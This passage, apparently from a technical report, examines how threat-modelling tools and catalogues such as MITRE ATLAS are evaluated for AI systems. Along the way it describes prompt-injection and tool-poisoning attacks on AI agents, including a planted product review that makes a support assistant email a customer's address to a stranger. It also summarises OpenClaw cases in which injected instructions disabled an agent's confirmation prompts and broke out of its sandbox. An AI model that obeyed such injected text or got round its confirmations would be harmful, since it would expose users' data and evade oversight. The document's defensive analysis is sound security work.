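Measured precision and recall depend heavily on the reference list. In the running example, a tool makes 30 suggestions for the retailer's support assistant, of which 18 apply, and 24 threats apply in all. Suppose the experts list only 18 of the 24:

| Applicable threats | On the experts' list | Not on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested by the tool | 13 | 5 | 18 |
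| Missed by the tool | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 6 | 24 |

An evaluator who has only the experts' list counts the five correct extra suggestions as errors, along with the 12 that really are wrong:

measured precision = 13 / 30 = 43%, when the true value is 60%

measured recall = 13 / 18 = 72%, when the true value is 75%

The kettle review attack could be one of those five. If the experts overlooked it, the tool loses marks for finding it.

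Measured recall is close to the true value here, but only by luck, because the calculation leaves out the one threat that both sides missed. If both had missed 11 threats, 34 would apply in all and the true recall would be 18 / 34 = 53%, but the measured recall would still be 72%.

One remedy is to show the experts the 17 suggestions that aren't on their list. If they accept the five correct ones, measured precision rises to the true 60%. But adding those five to the reference brings it to 23 threats, and the tool's recall becomes 18 / 23 = 78%. This is too high, because the reference now includes the tool's own discoveries but still omits the threat that everyone missed. A second tool tested against the same 23 threats would be at a disadvantage until the experts had reviewed its extra suggestions too.

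A catalogue can also serve as the reference, with the same drawback. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had teams of master's students, 57 students in all, apply STRIDE to a news publisher's digital publishing system. The teams used a catalogue of 12 threat trees, which break broad kinds of threat down into specific ones. Security experts decided which entries applied to the system. They counted a team's threat as correct only if it matched a catalogue entry, was possible under the stated assumptions and had a realistic description.

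| Course years | Participants | System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 41 students in 10 teams | No security controls | 81% | 36% |
| Third | 16 students in 4 teams | Authentication and authorisation added | 76% | 31% |

A real threat that a team found outside the catalogue would have counted as an error. Recall in this study also counts each kind of threat only once, however many places it occurs in, so a team got full credit for eavesdropping by describing it on one data flow. When the experts counted threats separately for each element of the diagram, an average of 214 applied to each team's part of the system, and the average team correctly described 21.

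Results varied widely around these averages. In the first two years, the best team found 53 of 55 kinds of threat (96%) and the worst found 8 of 60 (13%). The teams were students, and experienced professionals would probably have done better. The software they analysed also had no machine learning. Still, an evaluator who judged a tool against one team's list could have obtained very different results depending on the team.

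### Approval, agreement and repeatability

Asking experts to review a tool's output takes less work than having them write their own list. It can measure precision fairly well if they judge each suggestion strictly, as the bank's threat modellers did for Auspex. It is weaker when reviewers give one overall opinion after seeing the tool's answer, as they did for FRAME. An evaluator could test how critical the reviewers are by planting a few suggestions known to be wrong. If reviewers accept four out of five of these, their approval is weak evidence that the other suggestions are right.

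A correct suggestion can be useless if it is too vague to act on. Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka (2024), in *I’m Getting Information that I Can Act on Now*, interviewed 15 people, mostly software engineers and security experts, about threat reports for an online vaccination records system. The reports came from two tools for ordinary software, Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool and OWASP Threat Dragon. The participants mainly wanted specific threats and countermeasures, and the quality of the suggestions disappointed them. Some of Threat Dragon's entries had descriptions such as "A generic tampering threat". Someone may well be able to tamper with the component in question, so this entry could raise the tool's precision even though it doesn't help the team decide what to do.

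Agreement between models needs no experts at all, but two models can share the same mistakes. Agreement can also look high because most catalogue entries don't apply to a given system. Suppose that a catalogue has 150 entries and that two models each suggest ten, with none in common. They still agree about the 130 entries that neither suggests, which is 87% of the catalogue. Cohen's kappa exposes the problem:

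expected agreement by chance = (10/150)² + (140/150)² = 0.876

kappa = (0.867 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876) = −0.07

A kappa slightly below zero means that the models agree no more often than chance would produce.

Lookups and logical rules always produce the same output from the same description and catalogue, but the output of tools based on language models may vary between runs. If the retailer ran such a tool twice and got 30 suggestions each time, with 24 in both lists, the overlap would be 24 of 36 distinct suggestions, or 67%. Settings that reduce randomness would make the runs more alike but not more accurate. The team might do better to keep the variation and merge the two lists, because the second run could contain applicable threats that the first one missed.

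Having several people describe the same system is a more demanding test of repeatability, because a program that runs the same way every time can still give two teams very different results. In the ThreatFinderAI experiment, participants who started from the same architecture diagram received lists of between 296 and 1,668 entries.

### Language models as judges

A language model can score the suggestions quickly, and its scores can be accurate if people check its scoring first. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a model to score written accounts of who was behind an attack and what had caused it. Senior security experts helped write the scoring rules, and the model had to justify each decision. Experts then reviewed its decisions on about 100 articles, and the researchers revised its instructions over two rounds. By the end, the model and the experts agreed more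 than 95% of the time.

That figure may overstate the judge's accuracy. The experts reviewed decisions that the model had already made and justified, which makes agreement more likely than if they had scored the articles independently. If the last round used the same articles as the first, the researchers had also tuned the instructions to those articles. A fairer check would compare the judge with experts who scored new articles without seeing its answers.

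A 2025 test of threat-modelling tools is a warning about less careful use. Three tools each generated threat models of a web application, an application that processes a message queue, and a set of devices that analyse video. Two of the tools, IriusRisk and ThreatCanvas, are commercial, and the third, STRIDEgpt, is an independent tool in which a language model writes the threats. Five small open language models then compared the tools' output with human-made threat models of the same systems, which were mostly found online and used in place of a team's work.

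The judges had passed a trial on two small invented threat models, in which they mostly agreed with a person, but on the real output they often disagreed with each other. STRIDEgpt suggested 17 threats to the video system, and the judges had to identify those involving a component the system didn't have. One judge counted 13, two counted three and two counted none. The judge that counted 13 had agreed perfectly with the person on this question in the trial. Some judges also reported invalid STRIDE categories in IriusRisk's output, but a person who checked found none. An ordinary program could have done this check without mistakes by comparing each category with the six permitted names.

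According to the judges, the tools found between 75% and 95% of the threats in the human-made models. But the test didn't measure precision, because the judges checked only whether each suggestion had a valid category and component, not whether the threat could really happen. IriusRisk suggested 87 threats to the video system and 57 to the message queue application, more than five times as many as the human-made models contained.

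Generic descriptions may also have raised ThreatCanvas's recall. One of its threats was that an attacker could impersonate someone at "the node", and it used the same wording for different components. A judge can easily match such a sentence to any spoofing threat on a human's list. Vague wording frustrated the people Jawad and colleagues interviewed, but it can improve a tool's recall in a comparison like this one. The countermeasures, which depend more on the details of the system, matched for only 20% to 55% of the shared threats.

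The test is also of limited use for judging language models, because only STRIDEgpt definitely used one to identify threats. IriusRisk used its rules engine, and it is unclear how ThreatCanvas identified threats. None of the three systems was chosen to test attacks on machine learning.

### How researchers tested the tools

The evaluations of the tools in the earlier sections differ too much for their results to be compared on one scale. The table lists what each evaluation could measure.

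| Tool or method | Design | Sample | Measure | Recall tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreatFinderAI | Comparison with a list by four experts | 7 participants, 1 healthcare platform | Whether participants found all the relevant threats; usability | Yes, but the tool could return its whole catalogue |
| Wäspi's retrieval method | Comparison with a list by four participants | 2 invented systems | Share of listed threats found; precision | Yes, with four threats per system |
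| Stevanovic and Wachter's rule writer | Comparison with known solutions | 54 web hacking exercises | Share of required flaws found | Yes, for conventional flaws |
| PriMod4AI | Comparison with another tool; agreement between two models | 2 systems with 22 data flows | Shared threat categories; kappa | Only against the other tool |
| ATAG | Demonstration | 2 applications | Whether the graphs contained the researchers' attacks | Only for those attacks |
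| Auspex | Review by each system's threat modeller | 8 banking systems, 246 suggestions | Precision | No |
| FRAME | Approval by system owners and three experts | 6 deployed systems | Agreement; rating from 1 to 10 | No |
| ThreatForest | Scoring by a panel of model judges | 7 sample applications | Scores from 0 to 1 | No |
| ASTRIDE | Training curves and examples | About 200 test records | Errors on records; examples of output | No |
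| ADMIn | Trials with developers | 2 image-based systems | Reasons for accepting or rejecting attacks | No |
| Brazhuk's ontology | Trial with developers | 3 developers, 1 system | Problems with the method | No |
| Bitton and colleagues' MulVAL extension | Demonstration | 1 invented network | Attack paths derived | No |

Stevanovic and Wachter had the most reliable reference answers, because someone else had written the solutions to their exercises. But those exercises involved conventional web flaws. For attacks on machine learning, the evidence about recall comes from ThreatFinderAI and Wäspi's method, which were tested on three systems in total, two of them invented. Each system in Wäspi's test had only four threats, so missing one lowers recall for that system by 25 percentage points.

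Auspex has the best evidence of precision, because the reviewers knew the systems and there were many suggestions. But the result comes from one bank and a model that is now old, so it doesn't predict how precise another tool would be on the retailer's assistant.

### Identifying attack techniques in incident reports

CyberThreat-Eval used a much larger set of expert labels than any evaluation in the table, although for a different task. Microsoft's security analysts read articles about real incidents and labelled the attackers' techniques with entries from MITRE's ATT&CK, producing 1,565 labels. Chen and colleagues then had four language models do the same work.

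| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 35% | 18% |
| GPT-4o, further trained on security data | 24% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini, further trained on security data | 18% | 14% |

For every 100 techniques that the analysts labelled, GPT-4o found about 23 and added nearly 60 that they had not labelled. Further training on security data made its results worse. One error paired a correct identifier with the name of a different technique. A program could have caught this by looking up the identifier in ATT&CK.

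The labelling results don't carry over directly to threat modelling. Labelling is easier in that the model reads about something that has already happened, whereas a threat-modelling tool has to work out what could happen to a system. But labelling also requires the exact technique, while a threat model may still be useful if the tool picks a neighbouring technique with the same countermeasure. Scoring against any expert list also counts a correct technique as an error if the analysts overlooked it.

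GPT-4o and o3-mini are also far behind current models, so the table shows how hard the task was for older systems but gives little evidence of how well current ones do it. The ThreatForest experiment used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its results aren't comparable because the model labelled attack steps it had written itself. Sonnet 4.5 is also more than a year old. To find out how well a current model works, a team should test it on a system whose threats the team already knows well.

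### Do lists help novices?

Catalogues and automated suggestions should be most useful to people who know little about security, provided they can use them. The students in the STRIDE study could consult the full catalogue and still overlooked about two thirds of the applicable kinds of threat. Scandariato and colleagues looked for particular threats that the teams kept forgetting and found none. They had the impression that the number of entries had overwhelmed the students. The tree for denial of service, for example, had 20 entries, including those in linked trees, and the teams missed almost three times as many threats in that category as they found.

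The students rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. The hours a team spent had no clear relationship to the number of correct threats it found. A program that had already removed the irrelevant entries might have made the task more manageable, but the study didn't include one.

The method did seem to broaden the students' thinking in another way. In the third year, the four teams wrote requirements for authentication and authorisation before and after using STRIDE. At first they assumed that users would log in somehow. After the analysis they also considered how customers could be sure they were on the real website, and required hard-to-guess passwords and sessions that expire. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on the system.

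The most direct evidence about catalogues comes from air traffic management. In *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls in Security Risk Assessment*, De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues (2015) had professionals assess a system's security. They report that participants without security expertise who used catalogues identified threats and countermeasures of the same quality as those identified by security experts without catalogues.

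Labunets describes the experiments in more detail in a doctoral thesis. Participants analysed a remotely operated airport control tower, which uses cameras and sensors instead of a view from the window. They used either a catalogue of 32 threats specific to air traffic or a general German catalogue of 621. Independent industry experts rated the quality of the results from 1 to 5. The researchers didn't measure precision or recall, because they didn't count threats; participants could have copied any number of irrelevant ones from the catalogues.

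The evidence for equal quality is limited. Of the 15 professionals, six had no security knowledge and used a catalogue, while five had security knowledge and worked without one. A later analysis found no significant difference in quality between these two groups, but with so few people it could have detected only a very large difference, so it doesn't establish that the quality was equal.

The design also left out the most useful comparison, which was with non-experts working without a catalogue. All the participants without one had security knowledge, so nobody knows how well the non-experts would have done on their own. A separate experiment with 18 students, who worked in pairs, also had no group without a catalogue, so it doesn't establish how much either of its two catalogues helped. Five pairs used the air traffic catalogue and four used the general one. The students found the shorter,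 specific catalogue more useful, but the pairs who used it didn't get significantly better results. This suggests that novices' preferences are a poor guide to which catalogue works.

### Do lists narrow what experts look for?

In the air traffic experiment, using a catalogue seems to have added to security experts' own knowledge, despite the risk that a ready list would replace it. The four experts who used a catalogue received significantly higher ratings than the five who didn't. De Gramatica and colleagues found that experts valued catalogues mainly as a source of common terms and as a checklist to make sure they hadn't forgotten anything.

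High ratings don't rule out the possibility that the catalogue narrowed the experts' thinking, because an expert could draw relevant, well-worded threats from it and still overlook a threat outside it. The shared terms may also have raised the ratings by making ordinary findings easier to understand. The three raters agreed only moderately (Kendall's W was 0.45 for threats and 0.47 for countermeasures).

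Two other observations suggest some narrowing. One professional who worked without a catalogue saw colleagues get lost in the general one and keep coming back with the same two or three items. In the STRIDE study, the students later wrote some requirements about data stores when the real concern was the information in them. Scandariato and colleagues attributed this to the method's data-flow diagrams. The first observation is one person's impression, and the second involves students.

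All of these studies concern conventional systems. The closest evidence from machine learning is a comparison by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, in which the STRIDE-based method failed to flag prompt injection. But the researchers applied the methods themselves, so the comparison doesn't measure how a list affects an independent expert.

To test directly whether suggestions narrow experts' search, researchers could give two groups of experts the same system, show suggestions to only one group, and count the applicable threats each group found outside the suggestions. A lower count in the group with suggestions would mean the list had narrowed their search. For a fair comparison, both groups would need the same total time, because reading 30 suggestions leaves less time for original ideas.

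Until someone runs such a test, a team can reduce the risk by brainstorming before it consults the catalogue. Several air traffic experts said they would work this way and use the catalogue afterwards to check for omissions. At the retailer, the security lead could spend an hour writing down threats to the support assistant before opening the tool's list. If the lead thought of the kettle review attack, it would already be written down even if the tool's 30 suggestions missed it.

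## Why applicable threats are missing from the catalogues

If the security lead's notes include a threat to the support assistant that the tool did not suggest, someone should search the catalogue for it by hand. If the catalogue has an entry for it, the tool's developers need to improve the linking. Otherwise, the threat is part of the coverage gap, and the remedy depends on why nobody has written an entry.

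| Why the tool missed the threat | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has discovered the attack | In 2016, the road-sign backdoor that BadNets introduced a year later | Research |
| Someone knows the attack but has not published it | The hosting company's testers find wording that makes the model ignore its instructions, and tell nobody until they have a fix | Disclosure |
| Someone has published the attack, but the catalogue's editors have not encoded it | Researchers demonstrate a poisoned add-on for AI agents some weeks before a catalogue has an entry for it | Faster editing |
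| The catalogue's scope excludes the threat | The retailer fine-tunes its model on tickets from customers who never agreed to this; CoSAI's Risk Map covers unauthorised training data, but ATLAS does not | A second catalogue |
| The catalogue lists the attack, but the tool does not match it | The entry for prompt injection comes sixth in a search that fetches five | Better linking |

The table's example of an undiscovered attack comes from the past because nobody can give a current one. The retailer can't tell undiscovered attacks from unpublished ones, but an unpublished attack is more dangerous because criminals may know about it. ATLAS leaves out both kinds by design. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, published research or a documented incident supports every technique. This rule keeps speculation out of the catalogue, but it also means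 that ATLAS always adds new attacks late.

People can easily think a threat is missing from a catalogue when the catalogue contains it but the tool has failed to match it to their system. In a recent data file, MITRE (2026) labels techniques with the platforms they concern, such as predictive, generative or agentic AI. If the retailer described its assistant only as generative AI, forgetting that calling an e-mail tool also makes it agentic, a filter would hide every technique labelled only as agentic. Leaving a component out of the diagram would also hide techniques that apply to it.

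### How much an old copy of ATLAS lacks

MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques. By October, it had added two case studies but no techniques. The table compares these releases with three later ones. The November 2025 figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's change log. The May 2026 figures come from CyberDefenders.

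| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 30 | 17 | 47 | 13 |
| October 2021 (2.2.0) | 30 | 17 | 47 | 15 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 66 | 46 | 112 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 84 | 56 | 140 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | About 101 | About 69 | About 170 | 57 |

ATLAS gained 65 entries in the 51 months to September 2025, or a little over one a month. It then gained about 58 in eight months, or about seven a month. A tool that still used the September 2025 copy in May 2026 would therefore have lacked about a third of the entries:

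missing share = (170 − 112) / 170 = 34%

It would also have lacked 24 of the 57 case studies, or 42%. The true share of missing entries may be higher than 34%, because the calculation uses net growth. If MITRE deleted five old entries in those eight months, it must have added 63 new ones. MITRE has since issued a data file labelled "2026.07", but its listed modification date is 27 May, so the counts may not have changed. Later monthly releases may well have widened the gap.

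A third of the entries isn't the same as a third of the threats to a particular system. Many of the recent additions concern agents, so a team with an image classifier would miss little, while the retailer might miss more. At least three of the newer entries matter to the support assistant:

- MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* describes malicious content that an attacker places where an agent's tool will fetch it, perhaps worded so that common queries bring it up. The kettle review is very similar.
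- MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers tampering with a tool that the agent already uses. For example, someone could alter the retailer's e-mail tool so that it sends a copy of every message to an outside account.
- MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers harmful tools that attackers offer for download. The retailer could install one while looking for a ready-made refund tool.

None of these is on MITRE's list of additions for September 2025, and their high identifier numbers (AML.T0099, AML.T0110 and AML.T0104) suggest that MITRE added them later. The entry on published tools also names the add-on registry of OpenClaw, an AI agent that MITRE investigated in early 2026.

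### New attacks and finer divisions

A catalogue can grow without anyone discovering a new attack, because its editors can split an existing entry into several. Of the 15 entries that MITRE added in September 2025, eight were sub-techniques. One new technique, "Data from AI Services", came with sub-techniques for document databases and agent tools, so one idea added three entries. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation", which a program that compared names would count as one technique deleted and another added.

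In a more extreme example, MITRE reorganised ATT&CK by consolidating 266 techniques into 156 and adding 260 sub-techniques, according to Reiber, Kennedy and Peris of the security company AttackIQ. The total number of entries rose from 266 to 416, or by 56%, mainly because the catalogue became more specific.

Splitting existing entries into finer ones probably explains less of ATLAS's recent growth, because about 35 of the 58 net additions between September 2025 and May 2026 were full techniques. But a full technique can also overlap with an older one. For example, an attacker who uses AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning may plant hostile instructions for the model to read, which overlaps with ATLAS's older entry for indirect prompt injection.

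Whether such an entry counts as a new attack depends on how the catalogue groups attacks. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts prompt injections by how the attacker's text gets the model to obey, for instance by appearing to come from a trusted source or by giving the model a reason to comply. They regard poisoned tools, poisoned memories and injections passed between agents as new routes for familiar kinds of text. ATLAS, by contrast, has separate techniques for some of these routes.

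Grouping attacks by their wording is useful for testing whether a model resists different kinds of manipulation. For threat modelling, the route an attack takes matters more, because each route leads to a different component, so screening customer reviews does not protect against an altered e-mail tool.

The retailer can therefore judge how much a missing entry matters by checking whether an older entry would lead to the same component and a similar countermeasure. For the kettle review, the entry on indirect prompt injection would do so, since it already points to the document store. For the altered e-mail tool, the September 2025 copy has entries on misusing an agent's tools and on compromised suppliers, but neither clearly covers someone tampering with the tool after installation, so this missing entry is more likely to cause a missed threat.

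### From publication to the tool

An attack appears in the retailer's tool only after someone publishes it, an editor encodes it, MITRE releases the new data and the developer updates the tool's copy. ATLAS records when MITRE created each entry but not when the attack was first published. A program can therefore calculate an entry's age, but someone has to search the literature to find out how long after the attack's publication MITRE created the entry.

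Even the creation date can be misleading. The tactic "Lateral Movement", for example, is dated 27 October 2025, but the 2021 version already had 14 tactics imported from ATT&CK, which has long included lateral movement. MITRE probably dropped the tactic and later restored it.

The last two steps are easier to estimate. If an editor finishes an entry just after a monthly release, the entry waits about 30 days for the next one. If the tool's developer updates the copy every three months, the entry may wait another 90 days. The retailer could receive it four months after MITRE encoded it, even if everyone kept to schedule.

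Many developers probably update less often, because nothing forces them to update. The software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces MITRE's instructions for building ATLAS data into another project. A developer who follows them gets a copy that stays the same until someone runs an update command and saves the result.

An update can also break the tool. The sample code in those instructions reads techniques from a list called "matrices", but the 2026.07 file has no such list and stores the techniques separately. Unless MITRE also supplies the old format, a developer who used the sample code would have to rewrite part of the program before it could read any new entries.

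### The OpenClaw investigation

Editors can work much faster when an incident attracts attention. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks across its user's programs without continuous supervision. MITRE (2026) investigated four cases from 25 January to 3 February 2026:

1. A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet, obtained passwords and keys for connected services, and gained full control of the agent's container through its chat window.
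2. Researchers published an add-on containing a hidden malicious prompt, which could run any code on the computer of a user who installed it.
3. A researcher created a link that could take over a user's computer with one click. The attack changed the agent's settings so that it no longer asked for confirmation, then broke out of its restricted environment.
4. Researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, hid instructions in a web page that made the agent run a script. The script added instructions to the agent's future system prompts, which allowed the attacker to keep sending it commands.

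MITRE published its report on 9 February, 15 days after the first case, and announced seven new techniques. It also found that all the techniques in the investigation had already been demonstrated or used in attacks elsewhere, so the seven were new only to the catalogue. MITRE responded quickly to a prominent case, but the delay between each technique's first demonstration and its addition to the catalogue must have been longer than 15 days.

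An older copy would have covered part of these attacks. The report's main table includes five techniques from the September 2025 release, such as changing an agent's configuration and planting false information in its memory. MITRE had described these weaknesses months before the OpenClaw cases.

The speed also left some records incomplete. For three techniques, including the one for changing an agent's configuration, the table gives "Still Under Investigation" instead of countermeasures. A tool that imported these records immediately could warn a team about the threats but not suggest how to counter them.

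MITRE also drew a graph of the attack paths and proposed using the most frequent techniques to identify the most likely vulnerabilities. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes these techniques as ones that adversaries rely on. But security researchers discovered or demonstrated all four attacks, and four cases are too few to estimate what criminals usually do.

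### Threats from outside ATLAS

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues at Polytechnique Montréal looked for gaps more systematically. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025) compiles 93 threats from three sources.

| Source | Threats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in ATLAS | 26 | 28% |
| AI Incident Database, a public collection of harm involving AI | 12 | 13% |
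| Peer-reviewed papers | 55 | 59% |

The researchers used cooperating GPT-4o agents to read more than 300 scientific articles. The agents retrieved relevant passages and extracted attackers' techniques, vulnerabilities and lifecycle stages, along with supporting evidence. The researchers then linked the results in a graph to compare the sources. They also examined 854 machine-learning software projects for known vulnerabilities.

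The table shows where the researchers found each threat, and a threat from a paper may also match an ATLAS technique. The 67 threats from the other two sources are therefore not necessarily missing from ATLAS. The 26 threats from ATLAS are incidents, not techniques, and the catalogue had 66 techniques by September 2025.

Foundjem and colleagues name three threats that they consider outside ATLAS's coverage. CoSAI's crosswalk, which used the October 2025 version of ATLAS, refers to entries that come close to all three.

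| Threat described as missing | Nearest ATLAS entries | What the entries may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a commercial language model through its public interface | Extract AI Model | Methods specific to language models |
| Leakage of data that a model has memorised | Exfiltration via AI Inference API | The role of memorisation |
| Using a model's own comparisons to improve an attack | LLM Jailbreak; Craft Adversarial Data | This particular method |

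In the last of these, the attacker asks the model to compare possible inputs and uses its choices to improve the next attempt. The method needs only text answers, so hiding the model's probabilities would not stop it. A team could find the right component from a general entry on jailbreaking and still not learn that this defence would fail. The claim that ATLAS lacked these threats therefore holds for specific methods but not for the broad kinds of attack, as was already the case when the paper appeared in December 2025.

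The researchers may have worked from older material. Tidjon and Khomh, two members of the group, published a similar study in 2022, *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*. It covered 89 attack scenarios from the same three kinds of source and the same number of software projects, 854. The newer study extended the analysis to recent language models but covered only four more attack scenarios.

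The paper also reports that convolutional neural networks, a design used mostly for images, were among the most frequent targets, but it wrongly gives GPT-2, a language model with a different design, as an example. A person should check automatically extracted records like these before they enter a catalogue.

### What researchers and companies publish

More than half of the 93 threats came from papers, so researchers' choice of problems strongly influences such a list. Researchers tend to choose problems with available data and models, which is one reason computer vision dominates FRAME's dataset. A catalogue based on the same literature will probably describe attacks on image classifiers in detail and contain less about, for example, an attacker who submits support tickets for a year.

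Researchers also prefer attacks they can measure easily. Standard benchmarks let them test hundreds of prompts overnight and compare the results with earlier papers. To find out what such benchmarks leave out, Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets of prompt injections, with 444,498 distinct attack texts, and classified thousands of the texts. They found that widely used benchmarks for agents test only part of the range of attacks. Participants in LLMail-Inject, a public competition that let them adapt their attacks, preferred kinds of manipulation that the benchmarks underrepresented.

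This is good evidence that benchmarks differ from what motivated people try, but weaker evidence about which attacks work. In LLMail-Inject and another competition, only about 2% of the distinct submissions succeeded. The merged collection is also selective, because it includes only datasets under one open licence that permits redistribution.

A catalogue's coverage also depends on who contributes to it. Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, reports that its collaboration with MITRE added 14 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS. MITRE's September 2025 release, which credits Zenity, had 15 additions in all. Zenity's expertise clearly helped to fill a gap, but similar gaps may remain where no company has a comparable interest in filling them. The 16 organisations in the more recent project that Cunningham and Dotter describe include five banks and a healthcare company, but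 no retailer.

Secrecy makes published cases overrepresent researchers' demonstrations. Researchers who break into AI systems usually want recognition, while criminals want to use their methods again. Victims may also stay quiet to protect their reputations or avoid lawsuits. The case that opens CyberDefenders' guide, an attack on a Microsoft model that allocated cloud resources, was an exercise by Microsoft's own security team. MITRE invites organisations to report incidents to its AI incident-sharing database, but the database can include only those that someone notices and chooses to report.

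The absence of published attacks on shopping assistants is therefore weak evidence that the retailer's assistant is safe. Another shop may have lost customer data through a planted review without discovering how, or may have decided not to tell anyone.

### Attackers often reuse known techniques

These gaps would matter less if most attackers used methods that the catalogues already contain, and there is some evidence that they do. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) links reports of cyberattacks to ATT&CK. It contains 1,273 links to only 269 different techniques and sub-techniques, an average of almost five links each. The five most common techniques are familiar ones:

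- copying tools onto a compromised machine;
- encrypting the victim's data, as in ransomware attacks;
- disguising malicious files;
- phishing;
- sending stolen data out through the channel used to control the machine.

According to MITRE, the part of ATT&CK that covers company systems had 697 techniques and sub-techniques in April 2026. If all 269 found in the reports belong to that part, they make up about 39% of it. A team that prepared for the most common techniques would be ready for much of what appears in these reports.

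However, this kind of evidence is partly circular. Someone who links a report to ATT&CK can choose only from its entries, so an unfamiliar method is recorded under the nearest entry or left out. The dataset can show that known techniques are common, but it can't show how often attackers use unknown ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), from Anthropic, has the same limit because it maps a year of real attacks onto ATT&CK. It also covers attackers who use AI, whereas the retailer needs to know about attacks on its AI system.

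The OpenClaw investigation is closer to the retailer's situation. Its most common techniques included direct and indirect prompt injection, both already in ATLAS. Damianakis and Psounis also cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 prompt injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. Attackers and pranksters are using a method the catalogues describe, although a scan for known patterns would miss unfamiliar ones.

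The argument is much stronger for conventional attacks. According to MITRE, the part of ATT&CK that covers company systems grew from 697 to 706 entries between April and October 2026, a net increase of 1.3%. ATLAS grew by about 52% in the eight months to May 2026. Some of that growth came from dividing entries more finely, but the retailer would still take a much greater risk by relying on an old copy of ATLAS than on an equally old copy of ATT&CK.

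## Finding and estimating threats that no catalogue lists

Even an up-to-date copy of ATLAS lacks attacks that nobody has published. A team can find some of them by starting from its own system and asking how each part could fail or do harm. It can also estimate how many threats it has missed, though the estimate is usually too low.

### Asking how each asset can fail

STRIDE-AI, which Mauri and Damiani (2022) present in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, combines Microsoft's six threat categories with failure mode and effects analysis, an older engineering method for finding out how a product could break. For each asset, the team takes four steps:

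1. List what the asset should do and what it must not do.
2. Note which other assets it depends on.
3. Describe the ways it could fail, for instance by doing something unintended.
4. Link each failure to the security property it damages, and so to a STRIDE category.

None of these steps requires knowledge of a published attack. Mauri and Damiani also redefine the security properties for machine learning. They consider a model available only if its outputs are useful, so flooding the training data with random samples counts as denial of service even if every server keeps running.

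They demonstrate the method on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. A device at each station signs the sensor readings, the energy company adds labels, and a separate platform trains the model. An attacker could tamper with the training data by adding false readings or changing labels. The expert can rule out false readings because the devices sign the real ones, but the signatures don't protect labels that the company adds later. A program would not draw this distinction from a general record for data poisoning.

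The method can also raise threats that have no precedent. Mauri and Damiani list denial of service as a threat to a project's requirements, although they know of no direct attack on requirements. As evidence, they note that badly written requirements have led to unexpected legal liability, but this sounds more like a mistake than an attack. Most of their other entries cite known attacks, and in the solar example the expert reads the threats from these prepared tables. When used this way, STRIDE-AI is partly a catalogue itself. The example has no reference threat model, so it gives no recall figure.

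### Asking which actions could be unsafe

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT. It identifies hazards before an accident happens, including those that can arise when no single part fails. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent. It then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, the team asks when the action would be unsafe and then what could cause that.

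In the retailer's support assistant, the language model controls the e-mail tool. STPA considers four ways in which sending an e-mail could be unsafe:

| Way of being unsafe | Example | How an attacker could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer needs an e-mail but does not get it | A warning about a changed delivery address never reaches the customer | Getting mail providers to treat the retailer's messages as spam |
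| The tool sends an e-mail it should not send | A customer's home address goes to a stranger | The kettle review |
| The e-mail goes out too early, too late or in the wrong order | Order details go out before the customer has logged in | Tricking the model into skipping the login check |
| The e-mails stop too soon or continue too long | Delivery updates keep going to a former partner | Keeping an old address on the account |

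The first row leads to a threat that a catalogue search would probably not find. An attacker opens hundreds of mailboxes, asks the assistant to send the return rules to each one, and marks every message as spam. Mail providers may then start filtering everything the retailer sends. If the attacker also has some customers' stolen passwords, they can redirect those customers' orders, and the retailer's warnings will land in spam folders. The retailer may not notice, because the tool reports only that it sent the message.

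None of the ten records in the lookup example's invented catalogue matches this threat. ATLAS has entries for attacks that stop an AI service or run up its costs, but here the assistant keeps working and costs little to run. Nobody injects a prompt, and the assistant should normally grant each request. The damaged asset, the retailer's standing with mail providers, isn't in the system diagram either.

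STPA identifies this only as a possibility. The retailer would still have to find out how many complaints its mail providers tolerate. The analysis also depends on the team's list of losses. A team that didn't count undelivered warnings as a loss would have left the first row empty.

### Recording what attackers can do

Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, propose an asset-centric method for AI agents. The three researchers, who work at Intel, sort assets into eight types:

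- inputs;
- outputs;
- details about outputs, such as confidence scores;
- datasets;
- model parameters;
- the criteria for validating or monitoring a model;
- the results of that validation or monitoring;
- hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).

They then divide an attacker's power over an asset into nine capabilities. Four concern reading: seeing all of the asset, seeing part of it, inferring something about it, and observing only when the system uses it. Four concern writing: making any change, making limited changes, influencing the asset indirectly, and contributing to it (adding data without being able to read the rest). The ninth is withholding the asset from others.

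"Contributing" is a useful category because it describes the kettle review exactly. Power over one component usually becomes weaker power over the whole, as these entries for the retailer show:

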